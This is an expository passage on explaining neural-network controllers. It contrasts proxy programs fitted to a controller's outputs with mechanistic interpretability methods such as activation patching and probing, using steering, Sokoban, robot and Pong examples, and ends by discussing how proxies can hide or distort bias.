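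Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that such proxies "must be wrong" and thinks people should stop calling them explanations. She says a completely faithful proxy would equal the original model, so nobody would need the original. If a proxy agrees with the original 90 per cent of the time, she adds, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, and people can't trust the explanations or the model.

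The trees that Chang and colleagues build match their networks on every input, but a large tree would be no easier to read than the network. When a proxy agrees with a network 90 per cent of the time, a developer who can run both can check whether they agree on a particular decision by comparing their outputs in that state.

This check doesn't answer Rudin's more important objection, which is that a proxy can match a model almost perfectly while using completely different inputs. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model of COMPAS's predictions that included race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so a model that uses race can imitate one that uses only age and criminal history, just as the angle-only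 program can imitate the distance-only one. Rudin considers it entirely possible that COMPAS doesn't use race beyond those correlations, but she hasn't shown that it doesn't, and outsiders can't easily check because the tool is secret.

She would call such proxies "summaries of predictions" or "trends", and for high-stakes decisions she would replace the black box with a readable model. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates her proposal as a burden of proof, under which nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects people's lives without proving that no interpretable model is similarly accurate.

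Readable models do not always perform as well as black boxes. Rudin's evidence that they can comes from predictions based on tables of meaningful data. She reports that a three-rule model based on age and past crimes predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms she compared on a fixed dataset differed by at most 1 per cent. A controller also has to cope with the states its own actions produce. The readable wind-farm controller achieved only part of the network's savings, and the pendulum formulas failed after a small change to the simulator. Rudin's proposal may still be right for some controllers, but someone has to test the replacement in the closed loop first.

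### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg separate two qualities that people often confuse. An explanation is *plausible* if it convinces people and *faithful* if it accurately reflects how the model reached its decision. The steering program is very plausible because anyone would expect steering to depend on heading and position, but it would be just as plausible if the network were doing something quite different. A readable proxy makes an explanation easier to follow and perhaps more convincing, but neither is evidence of faithfulness.

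They argue that people's judgements should therefore play no part in testing for faithfulness. Nor does an improvement in users' performance prove that an explanation is faithful. They imagine a system that is supposed to highlight the words behind a model's answer, but instead highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, yet none of the highlighting would reflect how the model works.

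They apply the same standard to models meant to be readable from the start, and warn that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs verifying. For example, researchers had treated attention, the part of a language model that weights some words more heavily than others, as a readable record of the model's reasoning, but later work cast doubt on this. The warning has less force against Rudin when the whole controller is a short formula, because its arithmetic is then the entire computation, but it matters more when only one part of a system is readable.

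The Model Assumption implies that a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations of models that make the same decisions. By that standard, a proxy method that returned the same program for the two networks with the cancelling angle would pass, but a researcher who looked inside them and correctly reported that one has a cancelling neuron would fail. This is a good reason to reject the assumption, at least for anyone who wants to know what happens inside a network.

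Jacovi and Goldberg don't expect any explanation to be perfectly faithful, because a simplification always loses something. They want researchers to measure how faithful an explanation is for particular tasks or regions of the input space. For the car, a developer might find that the program is a good guide to how the network uses distance near the centreline but a poor one near the canal. Output error alone can't measure this, since all three programs in the counterexample have zero error on the visited states.

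### Explanations that simplify on purpose

Scientists routinely explain things with models they know to be false. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas as if its molecules never interacted. They do interact, but at low pressure and high temperature the effect is small enough that the law works well, and students who learn it understand something real about gases.

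Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, defends proxies against what he calls the rationalization objection. According to this objection, a proxy probably doesn't give significant understanding because it computes a different function from the network and matches it imperfectly. Fleisher accepts both premises but denies that the conclusion follows, because the ideal gas law differs from real gases in the same ways and still helps us understand them.

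In his account, an explanation contains information about causal patterns, and one thing causes another if changing the first alone changes the second across a range of circumstances. His defence therefore supports the two-input program as an explanation of the network only if changing the angle alone changes the network's output roughly as the program predicts. We can't tell whether it does from the states visited in the counterexample.

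Fleisher's main example, a method called LIME, does better here. LIME takes one input, alters it many times, records how the black box responds, and fits a small linear model to the results. It once showed that a classifier was telling wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Wolves and snow appeared together in the training pictures, but LIME covers parts of a picture separately, so it could distinguish the effect of the snow from that of the animal. Recordings of normal driving contain no such deliberate alterations, so Fleisher's defence applies less well to a proxy fitted only to them.

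Fleisher lists three signs that a false model is a useful idealisation: it is simpler, it marks what makes no difference, and it directs attention to a particular causal pattern. He admits that simplicity proves little by itself, since anyone can write down a simple falsehood. The gas law shows the second sign, because it sets interactions between molecules to zero and a physicist can infer from this that they hardly matter. The steering program has no term for a combined effect of angle and distance because Synthify's template has none, so a reader can't infer from the omission that this effect hardly matters in the network.

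Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, describes how physicists can check the equivalent step. They can derive a more accurate equation with extra terms for the interactions, and those terms become vanishingly small where the gas law holds. A developer could do something similar by adding a term in angle × distance to the template, refitting the program and checking whether the error falls.

Sullivan, also a philosopher, agrees that an explanation can contain falsehoods and still be good, but thinks that some simplifications are misleading. In 2021 the Dutch health institute RIVM built a model of nitrogen pollution that, to save computation, ignored pollution from roads beyond 5 kilometres but tracked pollution from farms much further. The model therefore overstated farms' share of the pollution, and the cut-off was later removed. On the view of idealisation that Sullivan applies, a model may distort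 only what makes no difference to the result, and how far road pollution travels clearly made a difference.

She turns this into rules that someone can test. Let b be the black box and e the proxy. The *map* rule requires the same output for every input:

b(x) = e(x) for all x.

The *elimination* rule requires that if the proxy treats a group of inputs Y as irrelevant, removing them from the full set X leaves the black box's decision unchanged:

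b(X − Y) = b(X).

Sullivan argues that the map rule may not be enough, because people usually want the model's reasons and not just another model with the same predictions. Elimination gets closer to those reasons. Suppose the network computes the angle-only formula and the proxy is the distance-only program, which ignores the angle. In a state where both inputs are 1, setting the angle to zero changes the network's output from −0.1 to 0, so the proxy fails this test.

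However, elimination only catches inputs that a proxy wrongly leaves out. The two-input program leaves nothing out, so it passes automatically, even if the network ignores distance. The real steering program also uses both of its inputs and would pass for the same reason. The ideal behind the rule is to find the smallest set of inputs that makes the difference, so a stricter test would also check that the proxy needs each of its inputs. Sullivan knew of no experiment that had tested elimination for the leading explanation methods.

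Disagreement between proxies is a further difficulty for this defence, and Fleisher (2023), in *Explainable AI, Disagreement, and Idealization*, names it as one of the biggest problems for methods of this kind. Two idealised models can both be useful if they describe different aspects of a system. But the two-input and angle-only programs make opposite predictions about the effect of changing the same angle, and treating them as idealisations does not make both predictions right.

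### What the steering program explains on each view

When the angle is 0.5 and the distance is 1.0, distance contributes −0.313 to the steering program's output of −0.481. The developer wants to report that the network steered this way mainly because of the distance. On any of these views, she can't say that the network multiplies distance by −0.313, but what she can say depends on the view.

In Rudin's view, the program summarises a trend, in which the network's output tends to fall as distance grows, but doesn't explain any individual decision. If a decision is important enough to need an explanation, a readable controller should make it.

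Jacovi and Goldberg would treat her report as a claim about the network that may be more faithful on some parts of the road than on others. She needs evidence that it is faithful on this part, and a report can sound sensible without being faithful.

Fleisher would let her give distance as a reason, even though the program is only approximate, as long as changing distance alone affects the real network roughly as the program predicts.

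Sullivan would first ask what the report is for. A pattern that usually holds may be enough for a developer deciding where to look for a fault. But if she is telling an accident investigator why the car left the road, the program has to identify what made the difference in that particular state. The investigator also has to know that the program's straight-line form came from the template, not the network.

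## How mechanistic interpretability explains a controller

Networks with different internal computations can give identical commands, so researchers who want to know how a network steers have to look inside it. In mechanistic interpretability, they test each hypothesis about how it works by changing numbers inside the network and checking whether the output changes as they predicted.

### A steering network with two hidden units

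Imagine a very small steering network with two hidden units between its inputs and its output. The value of unit 1 equals the distance, the value of unit 2 equals the angle, and

δ = 0.2 · unit 2 − 0.3 · unit 1

The researcher doesn't know this yet. She drives the car and records the *activations*, the values that the units take while the network runs. Unit 1 rises and falls with the distance, so she suspects that it carries the distance to the output. She can't confirm this from the recording. Angle and distance tend to vary together in a closed loop, so a unit that tracks one will seem to track the other. A unit can also track something that the rest of the network doesn't use.

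She therefore runs the network on two states, then repeats run A with the value of unit 1 from run B:

| Run | Angle | Distance | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.20 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.14 |
| A, with unit 1 from B | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.04 |

If unit 1 carries the distance, the altered run should give the same command as an ordinary run with A's angle and B's distance. That command is 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.04, which is what she gets. If the rest of the network ignored unit 1, the output would have stayed at −0.20.

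A *feature* is a property that a network represents in its activations, such as distance here. A *circuit* is a group of connected features that together carry out a computation. *Activation patching*, also called an *interchange intervention*, replaces an activation with its value from another run. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, score a hypothesis by its interchange intervention accuracy, the percentage of swaps after which the network's output matches the prediction. For a steering command, the researcher would have to decide how close the output must be to count as a match.

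The swap may seem unnecessary, since she could have fed the network an angle of 0.5 and a distance of 0.2 and got the same 0.04. But consider another network, whose hidden units mix the two inputs:

p = angle + distance, q = angle − distance, δ = −0.05 · p + 0.25 · q

Multiplying this out gives 0.2 · angle − 0.3 · distance, so the mixed network produces the same command as the original for every input. Input-output queries therefore can't distinguish the two networks, but patching can. Moving p from run B into run A gives −0.185, and moving q gives 0.125. Neither result is 0.04, so neither unit carries the distance by itself. The distance is in the combination (p − q) / 2, and swapping that combination while keeping (p + q) / 2 fixed gives 0.04 again. Wu and colleagues call this kind of swap a *distributed* interchange intervention.

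As with the earlier network in which the angle cancels out, the difference affects the steering only if somebody alters or damages the network.

### Plans inside a Sokoban network

Researchers have applied these methods to networks much larger than two units. One network they often study plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a small walled grid until each one is on a target. The player can't pull a box, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. As with the car, each action changes the next state the network receives.

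*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game by trial and reward, with no explicit model of how moves change the board. The network plays well, which it could do either by planning or by applying many rules of thumb. It has three layers with memory. Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square of the board and updates them three times before each move.

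The team looked for two features of each square: the direction from which the player will next step onto it, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Either feature can also have the value "never". They trained *linear probes*, simple formulas that predict a property from activations, to predict these features. A probe that read only the 32 activations for one square predicted both features far better than similar probes that read the board itself. When the team drew the predictions as arrows, they usually formed routes from boxes to targets. The predictions also improved when the team made the network wait five steps before its first move.

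A probe can find information that the network never uses, so the team also changed the activations. They designed levels with a short route and a long one, where the network normally took the short one. On the squares of the short route they added the probe's weights for "never", and at the start of the long route they added its weights for the direction that leads along it. They left the network to work out the rest of the route. An intervention succeeded if the network then solved the level by the long route. There were 200 levels for the player's route and 200 for the route of a box, and the success rates in per cent were:

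| Layer changed | Player's route, probe weights | Player's route, random weights | Box's route, probe weights | Box's route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

These results are good evidence that the network uses the routes to choose its moves, though weaker for boxes in layer 1. The random weights are a less clean control than they appear from their averages. Their success rate on the player's route had a standard deviation of 33 to 38 percentage points across five sets of weights, so some random changes must have diverted the network quite often.

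Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined another network of the same design in more detail. They mapped each of the 32 numbers in a layer across the whole board and called each map a channel, so the three layers have 96 channels. They inspected all 96 by hand and found that 59 hold planned routes. A high value at a square in a "box right" channel means that a box there will be pushed right, so a researcher can read the plan without a probe.

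When the team erased what the 59 route channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6 per cent. Erasing the memory of the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 per cent. To rule out an effect of the number of channels, the team also erased the memory of 37 randomly chosen route channels, and the share fell by 41.3 per cent.

They then worked out from the weights how the network builds a route. Some weights extend it forwards from a box and others extend it backwards from a target, a few squares at a time. Obstacles produce negative values, which travel back along the route and erase dead ends. If two routes compete at the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. When they removed the connections behind this suppression, both routes stayed active. After they multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4, a network trained only on 10-by-10 boards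 solved a 40-by-40 level.

Neither a proxy program nor behavioural tests would have shown where the network stores a route before acting on it, or which weights to multiply by 1.4. A proxy fitted to the network's moves could still have predicted many of them, and a developer might have found a search program that makes the same moves. Behavioural tests had shown that extra time at the start raises the solve rate by 4.7 per cent, which suggests planning.

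The internal account also led to a new experiment, because a network that can keep refining its plan from one step to the next may need fewer layers within each step. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) compared Sokoban networks with and without memory between steps, using about the same amount of computation. The best network with memory had four layers and scored higher than the best one without memory, which had eight.

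### Changing a robot's movements from the inside

A *vision-language-action model* takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements for a robot. Developers make one by giving further training to a model that already handles images and text. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, asked whether the meanings of words survive this training and affect the robot. They studied two such models, OpenVLA and π₀. Some layers in these models compute their output as a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

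layer output = Σ aᵢ · wᵢ

Here aᵢ depends on the current images and instruction, but wᵢ never changes. The researchers listed the words in the model's vocabulary that each wᵢ favours most. Some favour words about slowness, and others favour words about speed or height. The researchers then grouped vectors with similar meanings and, while the model ran, set aᵢ to a fixed value for every vector in one group.

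In ten simulated tasks, groups of 10 or 20 "fast" vectors produced on average 27.7 per cent more arm movement than "slow" ones. This figure compares "fast" with "slow", so it doesn't show whether the "fast" vectors sped the arm up or the "slow" ones held it back. The team also tested a physical arm, with ten runs for each condition. The "low" group gave the lowest lifts and the "slow" group the smallest movements, but "high" and "fast" had about the same effect as no intervention. Randomly chosen vectors made little difference, so the vectors' meaning seems to matter.

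In the speed test on the physical arm, the team ran only the model's unaltered commands and recorded what the altered model would have commanded in the same states, so the test was not closed-loop. It shows that the alteration changed the model's output, but an arm that actually moved more slowly would have reached different states.

A proxy fitted to the commands might have summarised how speed depends on the arm's position, if a detector supplied that position. It could not have revealed the "slow" vectors, because they are not inputs. A developer who only queried the model from outside might even have wrongly concluded that it hardly represents slowness, because adding the descriptive word to the written instruction had a weaker effect than changing the vectors.

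More recent work tries to make robots succeed more often. In *RoboIRS*, Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a trained policy, π₀.₅, on 15 simulated tasks with unfamiliar backgrounds or object positions, choosing tasks on which it succeeded between about 10 and 85 per cent of the time. For each task they recorded up to ten successes and ten failures, and trained linear classifiers to distinguish the activations in successes from those in failures. They then added a multiple of the classifier's weights to the activations while the robot worked. Over 150 runs per task, the average success rate rose from 44.4 to 66.2 per cent. Adding a random direction instead gave 44.0 per cent. On two tasks with a physical robot, the success rate rose from 18 to 38 per cent.

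These gains are large, but they do not explain the controller. The classifier's weights point from success towards failure, so one would expect Lei and colleagues to subtract them. In 6 of the 15 tasks they added the weights instead, choosing the sign by trial, and 5 of those 6 tasks improved. When the robot had to put milk in a basket, for example, pushing its activations towards "failure" raised its success rate from 19.3 to 72.7 per cent. Lei and colleagues suggest that the weights measure some quantity that can be too low in one task and too high in another. They also warn that a direction that predicts the outcome may not cause it. The experiment shows that activations along this direction affect success, but not what they represent.

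The directions also seem to be specific to particular mistakes. In one task, the robot often picked up butter instead of alphabet soup. When the team reused the direction from that task in another, where the robot confused the soup with salad dressing, success fell to 46 per cent.

A proxy fitted to recordings could have shown when the robot tends to choose butter, but editing the proxy would not have changed the robot. But improving the robot doesn't always require access to its internals. Lei and colleagues also tried generating 16 candidate actions and having a separate classifier pick the best. This method averaged 58.6 per cent and beat the internal method on seven of the 15 tasks, but each decision took about eight times as long.

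Lei and colleagues also describe a study by Swann and colleagues (2026), who found some internal features for movements that a robot reuses across tasks and others specific to single memorised episodes. Swann's team confirmed some of these features by intervention. A proxy fitted to the training episodes could easily miss this distinction, because a memorised movement and a general one can look the same in those episodes.

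### A program taken from hidden states

A short program that explains a network can be derived from the network's internal workings. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao et al., 2024) presents MIPS, a tool that does this for recurrent networks, which carry a set of numbers called the *hidden state* from one step to the next. MIPS trains the smallest network it can find that performs a task perfectly. It simplifies the network's weights without changing its answers, then records the hidden states and sorts them into clusters. Finally, it looks for short formulas that describe how the network moves between clusters and writes them in Python.

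One network learned to add two binary numbers digit by digit. Its 10,000 recorded hidden states fell into four tight clusters, enough to encode two bits. One bit was the latest digit of the answer and the other was the carry. If c and d are the next two digits to add, the program that MIPS wrote amounts to

next answer digit = 1 if carry + c + d is odd, otherwise 0

next carry = 1 if carry + c + d > 1, otherwise 0

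This is how schoolchildren add, but in base two. A developer could have synthesised the same program from the network's answers alone, but MIPS also found the carry in the hidden state, so she can test whether the network uses it. Suppose c and d are both 0 and the carry is 1, which makes the next answer digit 1. If she replaces the hidden state with one from the cluster where the carry is 0, the network should output 0 instead. With a program synthesised only from the answers, she would first have to find out whether the network contains anything that corresponds to the carry.

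Michaud and colleagues did not run such swaps. They counted a task as solved when the program got every answer right, which is also how one might judge a proxy. MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, and GPT-4 Turbo, a language model that saw only examples of inputs and outputs, solved 30. The evidence for the MIPS programs goes beyond matching answers, because their variables come from the network's own states, but an intervention would strengthen it.

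The form of the program also depends partly on the tool. Michaud and colleagues print two programs for a network that adds up the last five numbers it has received. The one made with the simplification step stores the five numbers and adds them. The one made without it starts its five variables at 198, −11, −3, 483 and 0 and combines them in ways that few readers would recognise as a sum. Both programs give the same answers. The readable one describes the network after a change of internal coordinates, much as angle and distance are a change of coordinates from p and q.

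MIPS in its current form would not work on the car, because angle and distance are continuous. It assumes that a network's hidden states form a limited set of distinct clusters, and Michaud and colleagues report failures on tasks where the network stored continuous quantities.

### What circuits leave out and what they cost

Even the detailed Sokoban account is incomplete. Taufeeque and colleagues could not label 21 of the 96 channels, and they call their work a partial reverse-engineering. Erasing the memory of the channels outside the planned routes lowered the solve rate, so those channels still matter somewhat. If the network made a strange move, the cause could lie in a channel that nobody understands. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of mechanistic interpretability.

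Intervention scores, like fidelity, depend on the test. Bush and colleagues used probes to divert the player in more than 90 per cent of their levels. Taufeeque and colleagues used similar probes to change the player's next move and succeeded only 20.7 per cent of the time, compared with 53.2 per cent when they changed the channels directly. They argue that the probes had given weight to channels that only correlate with the plan. But the two teams also used different networks, and Bush and colleagues counted whole levels that the player solved by the long route, whereas Taufeeque and colleagues counted single moves, including many where the player was pushing a box and these channels had no influence.

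The work increases quickly with the size of the network. Taufeeque and colleagues could inspect 96 channels by hand. For π₀.₅, a single run of 30 steps produces about 55 million activations in the part that Lei and colleagues studied. They trained their classifiers in under three minutes, but to choose the strength of the intervention they tried five values with 20 runs each, or 100 runs per task before the evaluation began. They considered an exhaustive search for the best place to intervene too computationally demanding. By comparison, Synthify can synthesise a proxy for a small system in seconds.

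Häon and colleagues found that a vector's meaning can shift between models and tasks, so a developer who retrains a robot may have to label the vectors again. Their groups of vectors can also combine different behaviours, such as "slow and careful" and "slow and stuck", under one label.

### The dispute over interpretability illusions

A swap can produce the predicted output through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov and colleagues (2023) call this an "interpretability illusion", and Wu and colleagues dispute the term in their reply. Both teams discuss a toy network that copies its input x:

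unit 1 = x, unit 2 = 0, unit 3 = x

output = 0 · unit 1 + 2 · unit 2 + 1 · unit 3

In ordinary runs, only unit 3 affects the output, because the output does not depend on unit 1 and unit 2 is always zero. A researcher might wrongly believe that the sum of units 1 and 2 carries x to the output. To test this, she runs the network on 1 and on 5, then uses a distributed interchange intervention to transfer the sum from the run on 5 to the run on 1. The intervention raises the sum from 1 to 5 and divides the increase equally between the two units. Their values change from 1 and 0 to 3 and 2, while unit 3 stays at 1. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as her mistaken hypothesis predicts.

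Makelov and colleagues check for such cases by removing the part of the change that has no effect through the output weights and repeating the swap with what remains. If the effect becomes much smaller, they call the original result an illusion. Wu and colleagues apply this check to unit 3, which Makelov and colleagues themselves regard as the true carrier of the signal. The output falls from 5 to 1.8, so by this check the correct explanation would also count as an illusion.

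Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from real language models. In one experiment on GPT-2, swaps in certain layers matched the predictions at most 4.2 per cent of the time, although the model does the task correctly 91.6 per cent of the time. They interpret this as a failure to find any relevant structure. More generally, they see the supposed illusions as facts about how networks spread information across units, which they think good methods should be able to discover.

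The reply shows that the check is unreliable, but the researcher in the toy example is still wrong about how the network copies its input in ordinary runs. She could discover this without the disputed check, because the output doesn't change when she holds units 1 and 2 at zero but disappears when she holds unit 3 at zero.

### More than one circuit for the same steering

Rudin objected that a proxy can match a model while using different inputs, and circuits have a similar problem. Suppose that a steering network has three hidden units which all equal the distance, and that

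δ = −0.3 · unit 1 + 0.3 · unit 2 − 0.3 · unit 3

One researcher claims that unit 1 does the steering while units 2 and 3 cancel out, and her colleague claims that unit 3 does it while units 1 and 2 cancel out. Each takes the value of the unit she thinks does the steering from a run with a distance of 0.2 and puts it into a run with a distance of 1. Both correctly predict a command of −0.06. Their predictions would also be correct for any other pair of distances, so both hypotheses have an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 per cent. Wu and colleagues make the same point about the toy copying network, which they compare to computing x − x + x, which copies x in two different ways.

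A perfect score for one circuit therefore doesn't rule out another. But the two researchers can test further by swapping units 1 and 3 together. The output is then 0.18 instead of −0.06, which neither claim predicts, so they learn that a complete account has to include all three units. By contrast, two developers whose proxies agree with the network on every input can't settle their disagreement with any further query.

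### Proxy and mechanistic explanations compared

| | Proxy explanation | Mechanistic explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The controller's outputs, live or recorded | Weights and activations, and a way to change them |
| Question answered | What does the controller do in these states? | Which internal computations produce the output? |
| Evidence | Outputs that agree | Internal changes that have the predicted effect |
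| Cost | Seconds for a small controller | Inspection by hand for a small network, many trial runs for a robot |
| Typical error | Giving a reason that the network doesn't use | Mistaking part of a circuit, or an unused pathway, for the whole mechanism |

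## What a proxy shows and hides about bias

Shi and colleagues suggest that developers can find a controller's biases by reading its proxy program. "Bias" can mean two things here, and each needs its own test. A controller has an *offset* if its output is always too far in one direction, as in a car that pulls slightly to the left. To find an offset, a developer checks what the controller does in states where it should do nothing. A controller is also biased if it relies on an input that should not affect its decision, such as the colour of the car in front. To find this misplaced reliance, the developer changes only that input and checks whether the output changes.

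Machine-learning papers also call the constant in a formula a "bias term", and Shi and colleagues use the name for the last coefficient in their sketch. Every Synthify program has such a term, so its presence doesn't indicate a fault.

### The constant in the steering program

When the car is on the centreline and pointing straight ahead, the steering program outputs its constant, −0.272, where a balanced controller would be expected to output zero. With the car pointing straight, the output reaches zero only at a distance of −0.87 metres, nearly halfway to the 2.0-metre limit. If a signal of zero keeps the car on its heading, the program can drive straight along the road only from this position, so a car that settles will settle there, 1.13 metres from the limit on one side and 2.87 metres from the limit on the other.

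A developer who reads this may suspect that the network also keeps to one side. However, the fitting process can produce a constant even if the network has no offset. Suppose a network steers by −tanh(d), which is zero on the centreline and treats both sides alike. At distances of 1 and 2 metres it outputs −0.76 and −0.96, and the straight line through those two points is

δ = −0.20 · d − 0.56

This constant is twice the size of the steering program's, and it exists only because both points lie on the same side of the road. Synthify starts the car from random states, which should make its sample less lopsided, but its search stops before the fit is exact.

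The program's published error of 0.07 can't be compared directly with the constant, because Shi and colleagues do not state the range of steering signals that they rescaled. If that range is R, the error in steering units is 0.07 · R, which is smaller than the constant only if R is below about 3.9.

| Possible range | Average error in steering units | Error compared with the constant |
|---|---|---|
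| 20 (the regulator's limits) | 1.4 | Five times as large |
| 3.9 | 0.27 | About equal |
| 1.9 (the program's own outputs on the road, with the angle in radians) | 0.13 | Half as large |

Even with the smallest of these ranges, the constant might not come from the network, because the error is an average over a whole run, and the network and the program could differ by more than that at the centreline.

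The developer can test whether the network has the offset with one query, giving it an angle of 0 and a distance of 0. An output of about −0.27 would mean that it does, while an output of zero would mean that the program's constant is an artefact at that point.

She can extend the test to the rest of the road by comparing mirror-image states:

offset = ½ · [ π(η, d) + π(−η, −d) ]

In the steering program, the angle and distance terms cancel, so this formula gives −0.272 for every pair. A network's offset can vary. For example, a network might output 0 on the centreline, −0.6 at one metre to one side and 0.2 at one metre to the other. Its offset would then be 0 on the centreline and −0.2 a metre away, and no program with a single constant could represent both values. On a grid with one-degree and 10-centimetre steps, the whole test takes 3,710 pairs and the centreline query, which is quick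 for a network of this size.

The real violations Synthify found for the car covered all four parts of the specification, so the network sometimes leaves the road on each side. Shi and colleagues do not report how many violations occurred on each side, but a strongly lopsided count would be a reason to suspect an offset.

If the network does have an offset, that offset may still be correct. On a road that slopes to one side, a controller has to steer slightly uphill to go straight. The developer should check whether the plant itself is symmetric between left and right before she calls the offset a bias.

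### A shortcut in Pong

Misplaced reliance is harder to spot than an offset because it may do no harm until conditions change. Researchers found an example in the Atari game Pong. The game moves the opponent's paddle up or down to follow the ball, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's height. A player can therefore do well by watching the paddle instead of the ball.

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, discovered that trained agents do this. They built agents that choose an action in three stages:

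1. Identify the objects on the screen and list their properties, such as position, size and colour.
2. Calculate relations between the objects with functions that people can read, such as the vertical distance between two paddles.
3. Choose an action from these properties and relations.

In the third stage, a small neural network was trained by trial and reward and then distilled into a decision tree. An engineer can read the tree to see whether it uses the distance to the ball or to the opponent's paddle.

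They also examined ordinary deep agents, which work directly from the picture, using importance maps that mark the parts of a picture affecting a decision. The maps looked sensible, but when the team hid the opponent, the deep agent failed even to catch the ball. An importance map can show that the opponent's paddle matters without showing what the agent uses it for.

Delfosse and colleagues could correct the problem in their agents by removing the opponent's position from the distance calculation, which forces them to rely on other information, such as the ball's position. Editing a network's proxy in this way would not correct the network.

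This is a success for reading a program derived from a network, but the conditions were favourable. The tree replaced the network as the controller, so there was no separate network for it to misrepresent. The small network and the tree had the same inputs, and each input had a plain meaning because people had chosen it. An existing tool supplied the objects' positions, so the agents did not have to find them in the picture.

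An external proxy could easily have missed the same shortcut. The program that Penkov and Ramamoorthy extracted from a Pong network uses the ball's position but no information about the opponent. Because the opponent follows the ball, such a program could also imitate a network that relies on the opponent. They studied a different network from the one above, and it may well have followed the ball, but they did not test this by hiding or freezing the opponent.

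In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) made tests of this kind for many Atari games. They could not edit the games' code, so they changed values in the console's memory while the games ran. In one version of Pong, they kept the opponent still whenever the ball moved towards the agent. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, they stopped all the cars.

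These changes should make a game easier or leave it equally hard, so if an agent does worse after one, greater difficulty is unlikely to be the cause. Across 17 games and about 30 variations, every type of agent did significantly worse. The agents built on readable concepts lost the least, about 20 per cent. In a separate study, 128 people each played one of 15 games and then a variation of it, and they adapted far better than the agents.

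A drop in score does not by itself show which input caused it. A Freeway agent may fail because it relied on moving cars or because a screen of stationary cars is unlike anything in its training. The Pong test is more specific because it changes only the opponent's movement, but an unfamiliar picture could still contribute to the drop.

Blüml and colleagues argue that altering the environment is the only way to expose such shortcuts explicitly in black-box agents. This seems too strong, because a researcher can also intervene on the network's activations, and a developer can change one number in the car controller's input without changing the road. But Blüml and colleagues are right that someone has to change something and observe the agent itself.

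Somebody also has to decide which inputs should matter. Delfosse and colleagues note that colour is irrelevant in Pong but distinguishes vulnerable ghosts from dangerous ones in Ms. Pac-Man. A developer can see that a program uses colour, but she has to know the game to decide whether this is a bias.

### Inputs that the proxy leaves out

The car can have a shortcut much like the one in Pong. Suppose it has an extra sensor that measures w, its sideways distance from the vehicle ahead. In training, the vehicle ahead always keeps to the centreline, so w always equals d. Suppose also that the network learns

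δ = −0.1 · d − 0.2 · w

A developer synthesises a proxy that uses only the angle and the car's distance d from the centreline. The best program is δ = −0.3 · d, which matches the network exactly in every training state. She concludes that the car steers by its distance from the centreline, but two-thirds of its response is to the vehicle ahead.

If that vehicle then pulls 1.5 metres to one side while the car is on the centreline, the proxy outputs zero, but the network outputs 0.3 and the car starts to follow the vehicle. The proxy left out the extra sensor and attributed its effect to distance. In general, if the network's coefficients are a for d and c for w, and w is k times d, the proxy's coefficient for d is a + c · k.

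Synthify's sketch would keep the sensor, but the search could still divide the effect wrongly between d and w. Methods that favour short programs are more likely to omit an input, because a second input with the same information makes the program longer without improving the fit.

### Proxies that fit some groups better than others

A proxy can include every input and still distort a bias if it imitates the network better for some cases than for others. Most of the evidence on this comes from models that make decisions about people. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, used four datasets to predict income, law students' bar exam results, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. For each dataset, they trained a neural network and a simpler model, a logistic regression. They then fitted two kinds of proxy to each model: a small decision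 tree and a generalised additive model, which adds up curves as the readable wind-farm controller does.

They measured how often a proxy agreed with its model, both overall and within each sex or racial group. Agreement for the worst-served group was 0 to 13.5 percentage points below the average. The typical difference between two groups was 0.1 to 7.4 points.

The upper end of both ranges comes from the bar exam data, which had five racial groups. In the other three datasets, the group with the lowest fidelity was never more than 1.5 points below the average. A developer therefore can't tell from average fidelity alone whether the gaps between groups are large. The group with the lowest fidelity was not always the minority, and training the trees on equal numbers of examples from each group did not reliably reduce the gaps.

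In *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024), Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues used simulated data to look for causes of the gaps in fidelity between groups. Their proxies were LIME's local linear models. The gaps grew when the training data covered less of the disadvantaged group's range, when the same input had different effects in the two groups, and when the black box had no access to a variable that affected the outcome. These effects were larger when the black box was a neural network than when it was a linear model. Because the black box itself lacked the variable, this experiment does not test what happens when only the proxy omits an input.

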